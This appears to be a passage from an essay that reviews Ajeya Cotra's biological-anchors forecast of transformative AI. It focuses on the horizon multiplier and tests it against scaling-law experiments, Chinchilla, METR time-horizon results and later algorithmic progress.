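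Karnofsky replied that he didn't expect the exact GPT design to work either, but that something fairly close to it was a strong contender. He thought that enough computation for the brute-force method, and decades to develop new ideas and training environments, still gave a soft limit. He called a slightly modified version of the assumption "tentative and probably true".

Yudkowsky is right that if training cannot find a suitable network with any amount of compute, no value of H gives a date. Cotra allowed for something like this by giving a 10% probability to training needing more compute than any of her anchors implied. But both men mostly report suspicions about whether the method works. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that in most cases where the report's contemporaries challenged its assumptions, the challengers proved wrong. Yudkowsky's doubts did not make him expect AI later, since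 he thought it might well come sooner by another route. Karnofsky concedes that the report gives people who expect AI soon on other grounds no positive reason to change their minds.

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the 2050 median. He cited a half-joking law, named after Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away, and wondered which adjustable inputs had produced the usual answer. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people had reached 15 years or less from the same analysis. This is a fair answer to the charge that the method always gives 30 years. It also shows how much the forecast can vary with the choice of inputs, among which H allows the most variation.

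In the comments, readers argued about whether the environments Karnofsky was counting on would exist. One said that language models were a lucky case, because so much written text was already available, and that people mainly notice tasks with data that is easy to make. Another replied that a company spending $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend a tenth of that on 2,000 professionals, at $100,000 a year for five years, to build environments and collect data. That might work well for tasks that experts can grade in an afternoon, but it would help less with tasks whose results take years to appear, which most need a long horizon.

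### His dates in 2025

In an email published by Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky plays down such disputes. He writes that climate scientists also have intricate debates that depend on parameters nobody can reasonably estimate, and that this is no reason to dismiss their broad conclusions. He thought the broad picture was a better place to start than his exchange with Yudkowsky.

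In 2021, Karnofsky said he would have a hard time understanding anyone who put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. He later put it at more than 50% by 2036, "indeed by 2031 or so", in a comment on Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). The post accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad timelines control its funding, with Cotra's report as the main example.

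Karnofsky accepted that his old dates might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was, but he knew of very few people whose equally specific forecasts looked more correct. He now credited Kokotajlo with having been more correct in an exchange between them, apparently the one about 2036. He didn't say which of the report's assumptions had failed, so his new date is not direct evidence about H.

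Karnofsky also defended the foundation's decisions. He wrote that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had been enough to justify urgent action, and that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. When he wrote this, he worked at the AI company Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* points out that he has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success because his wife is its co-founder and president.

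His new date is also hard to compare with Cotra's, because she was forecasting a tenfold rise in economic growth. In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett wrote that a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for that rise, and that his own median was around 2045.

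## Tests of the horizon multiplier and what has happened since 2020

Karnofsky relied mostly on reviewers' opinions and intuition when he called Cotra's horizons too long, but part of the question can be tested by experiment. A researcher can lengthen a task's horizon, keep everything else the same, and measure how much more training a model needs. Hilton, Tang and Schulman did this at OpenAI in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, with rewards for good results.

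### A task with an adjustable horizon

Hilton and colleagues trained models of many sizes on three simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task of identifying handwritten digits. Game scores don't rise smoothly with training. In the shooting game StarPilot, for example, a model needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but not much more to score 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues therefore rated each model by the smallest amount of compute with which a model of any size could reach the same score. On this measure, performance followed a scaling law much like the one for language models.

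The researchers used the digit task to study horizons. At each step the model is given a random digit, classifies it, and immediately receives a reward of 1 or 0. The reward depends only on that answer, but the researchers set the training algorithm to spread credit for it over earlier answers too, across a window of roughly *h* steps, and varied *h* from 1 to 256. Only the answer that earned the reward gets credit when *h* is 1, but when *h* is 256 the algorithm also credits hundreds of unrelated answers, so the model needs more data to average out the resulting noise.

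The number of steps that a model needed to reach 99% accuracy was close to

a + b × h

where a and b depend on the model's size and the target accuracy. The fit was worse for short horizons and large models. The researchers had predicted this form from theory: part of the noise in training comes from the task itself, and another part comes from misplaced credit and grows roughly in proportion to *h*. Lengthening the horizon mostly changed the coefficient of the scaling law, which multiplies the compute for every model size, rather than the exponent, which determines how fast compute rises with size. The exponent did seem to shift a little, but they attribute this to larger models that had not trained for long enough.

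This supports Cotra's decision to treat H as a separate multiplier. But her formula has no fixed part, so it can give a much larger figure. Suppose a is 99 million steps and b is 1 million. A model then needs 100 million steps when *h* is 1 and 199 million when *h* is 100, so a horizon 100 times as long only about doubles the training. For the longer horizon, Cotra's formula would give 10 billion steps. Training becomes roughly proportional to the horizon only once b × h is much larger than a, and Hilton and colleagues don't know whether any realistic tasks reach that point.

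Sparse rewards could push the estimate back up. The digit task gives a reward at every step, and a wrong answer has no effect on which digit comes next. On a real long task, the model may receive a single reward at the end, and an untrained model may never earn it. The experiment doesn't measure how much exploration it takes to find something that works, or the work of building easier tasks to start from. Its horizons also span a factor of 256, while Cotra's span a factor of a billion.

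The coefficient can vary a great deal between tasks. A model of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota as on digits with *h* at 1, although the exponents are similar. Horizon length is a plausible reason, but the two tasks differ in many other ways. The Dota results also support Cotra's view that standard training is inefficient. Hilton and colleagues estimate that even an infinitely large model of this kind would need 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person.

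### The exponent, and the difficulty of measuring H

Their exponents also varied widely, from about 0.25 to 1.5 when converted into Cotra's α. If a model grows 100,000-fold, the data it needs grows 18-fold at the lower value and about 30-million-fold at the higher one, a difference nearly as large as the one between short and long horizons. Hilton and colleagues don't trust the exact values, partly because they did not tune the training separately for each compute budget.

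For language models there is a much better measurement. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 of them and found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which makes α equal to 1 instead of Cotra's 0.8. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, was trained on four times as much data as a model four times its size, and outperformed it. In a discussion opened by nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hilton calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time would need ten times more compute than Cotra's exponent implied, which would delay her forecast by a few years. Cotra's estimate of 3e14 parameters is only about 1,700 times larger than GPT-3's 175 billion, which reduces the correction to a factor of about four.

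Oddly, a discovery about how to train models more efficiently makes the forecast later. As nostalgebraist explained, this happens because Cotra sets the model's size by comparison with the brain. Her forecast therefore depends on when a model that takes enough compute to run can be trained, even if smaller models keep getting better in the meantime. Her range for α already gave substantial probability to values of 1 or more, so her full distribution needs a smaller correction than her central value does.

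Epoch examined the multiplier, H, and reached what its researcher called a weak conclusion, that H is not much use in practice for estimating the compute that transformative AI needs. One way to find H for a task is to fit scaling laws to many training runs, but this is so hard to do well that even OpenAI had made mistakes with it. The other is to reason about how long the task's feedback loops are. That probably overestimates H, because people get useful feedback before a loop ends. For example, someone learning to run a company gets a lot of it long before the annual results.

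Training a model on easier tasks first also weakens the link between a task's length and the compute needed to learn it. Epoch suggested splitting training into phases and estimating each with its own horizon, but had not tested this. Its researcher would keep a broad distribution like Cotra's but lean towards shorter horizons, because developers had often found ways to turn long problems into short ones. That seems a reasonable inference, though the problems developers chose to work on were probably the easier ones to shorten.

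### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years after the report, Cotra moved her own median estimate for transformative AI about ten years earlier, to 2040. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave a 60% probability by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. She had been picturing one that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, especially in science. Now she thought it only had to automate most of the work of AI research and engineering, because faster progress in AI would soon lead to models that could do the rest. Such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and that need had been her main argument for long horizons.

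Programming also suits short-horizon training. Models have a huge amount of code to learn from, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking behind the experiment. Cotra therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for her original short-horizon hypothesis.

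Cotra shortened H by choosing an easier task, not because of new evidence that long-horizon training took little compute. She wrote that she had seen little sign of that. Some people had pointed to EfficientZero, which learned video games from about two hours of play each, but she replied that a person needs perhaps 15 to 60 seconds to grasp what it had learned about how a game works. The change depends on her assumption that AI research can be automated without skills that take a long time to learn, such as judging which research directions will succeed.

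### How developers train models now

Developers still first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then use reinforcement learning on longer tasks, such as fixing a program until it passes its tests. The model may take dozens of actions before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded.

In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of long episodes in this second phase. Their models use software tools to complete a task within a limited number of steps and receive a single reward at the end. Raising the limit increased the success rate only up to a point, but the cost of training kept rising in proportion to the length of the attempts. Earlier researchers had found that starting with a high limit can make training collapse or teach a model to waste steps, and that raising the limit gradually works better.

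Zhang and colleagues set the limit a little above the length of most of the model's successful attempts, so it rises or falls with the model's ability. This gave the best success rates and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step. The gradual approach addresses the problem the digit task left out, because the model can already earn some rewards before it moves on to longer attempts. It also makes the average episode shorter than the longest one. But Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how the number of attempts a model needs changes with the length of those attempts, which is the relationship H depends on.

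Until recently, reinforcement learning had a small share of the compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forecasting post, estimates that it will become a sizeable share of spending in 2026 or 2027. Even a large share would barely raise H as Cotra averages it. Suppose a developer spends half the compute on next-token prediction and half on hour-long episodes. The episodes double the total experience but add very few data points, so the average horizon roughly doubles and stays near the bottom of her short range. This describes the models that developers have built so far, but a transformative model might need a much larger share of long episodes.

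### What METR's results say about short horizons

These models now complete tasks far longer than the feedback loops in most of their training. METR times professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on a set of tasks, then fits a curve relating an AI agent's success rate to how long the professionals took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

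The horizon was about two hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

Estimates of AI time horizons are rougher than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans, but that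 the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

In his 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander takes METR's results to mean that the "seconds" anchor "is ruled out", because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is well into tasks that take hours, yet it isn't transformative. His argument assumes that, under the short-horizon hypothesis, a transformative system only needs to do short tasks. But the hypothesis is about the feedback loops in training, and its median estimate of the compute needed to train such a system is 1e31 FLOP. No developer has trained a model with that much compute, so the hypothesis hasn't failed.

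If anything, METR's results support the short-horizon view. In 2020 it was an open question whether skills from short-horizon training would carry over to long tasks, and they have done so well enough for models to do a day's programming. Reinforcement learning accounts for some of this. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up much of the compute. So longer episodes may have mattered a great deal, but developers needed few enough of them that total compute stayed low.

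Cotra, who now works at METR, has also raised her forecast of these horizons. In January 2026 she expected the best 50% horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She also argues there that long projects divide more easily than short ones. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can do different parts of a month's work, and very few tasks really take a year from start to finish. If so, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

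Redwood Research gives a related explanation in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering. It estimates that the public models of March 2026 could succeed about half the time at some programming jobs that take a person between a month and several years, provided the results were easy to check and the job needed no new ideas. A model can write its own tests for such a job and keep improving the program until it passes them, so feedback comes quickly even though the project is long. Developers can also train models on these jobs more easily because a computer can grade them.

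Progress is slower where feedback is slow or unclear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This only weakly supports Cotra's worry about long horizons, since a task can be hard to judge even when the answer comes immediately. But a choice of research direction is both hard to judge and slow to prove right, and her 2022 forecast depends on automating that kind of work.

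Benchmark tasks may also be easier than ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's figures with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies report. Some of that gap may be extrapolation error, because Naam estimates the METR figures from the models' scores on another index.

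### Faster growth and the missed date

Alexander blames the late date mainly on algorithmic progress. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute, which counts both the amount of computation and how efficiently developers use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold, from 3.6 times more computation and algorithms 3 times as efficient. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 68% a year, still well below the actual rate, and she assumed slower progress for a transformative model. Later research found much faster progress on difficult tasks than on easy ones like image classification.

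Growth at these rates also makes H matter less to the timing. The short and long medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which takes about 13 years to cross at 3.6-fold annual growth and about seven at 10.7-fold, compared with 18 at Cotra's slower long-run rate of about 2.5-fold. The table starts from about 1e23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 and shows when the largest training run would reach each median if growth never slowed.

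| Hypothesis | Median training compute | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1e31 FLOP | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 FLOP | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 FLOP | 2047 | 2035 |

On the same basis, the largest runs of 2026 use about 2e26 FLOP, equivalent to about 1.5e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is still only about 1/70 of the short-horizon median. The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, but the growth in computation is in line with growth in the world's total AI chip capacity, which has been about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

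Alexander is right that the growth rate had a large effect. He reports that John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model and got a date of 2030 instead of 2043. But algorithmic progress can't fully explain Cotra's date of about 2050. Steady 3.6-fold growth would reach even the medium-horizon median in 2041, so much of the remaining delay probably comes from the limits she placed on spending, hardware and algorithms.

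Alexander also says that the choice of horizon makes little difference over so many orders of magnitude. That is true for Cotra's weighted median, but the horizon matters to someone who has to choose between the anchors. Even at the faster rate, it determines whether the compute becomes available in 2028 or 2035, and the later date would require growth to continue at that pace for almost another decade.
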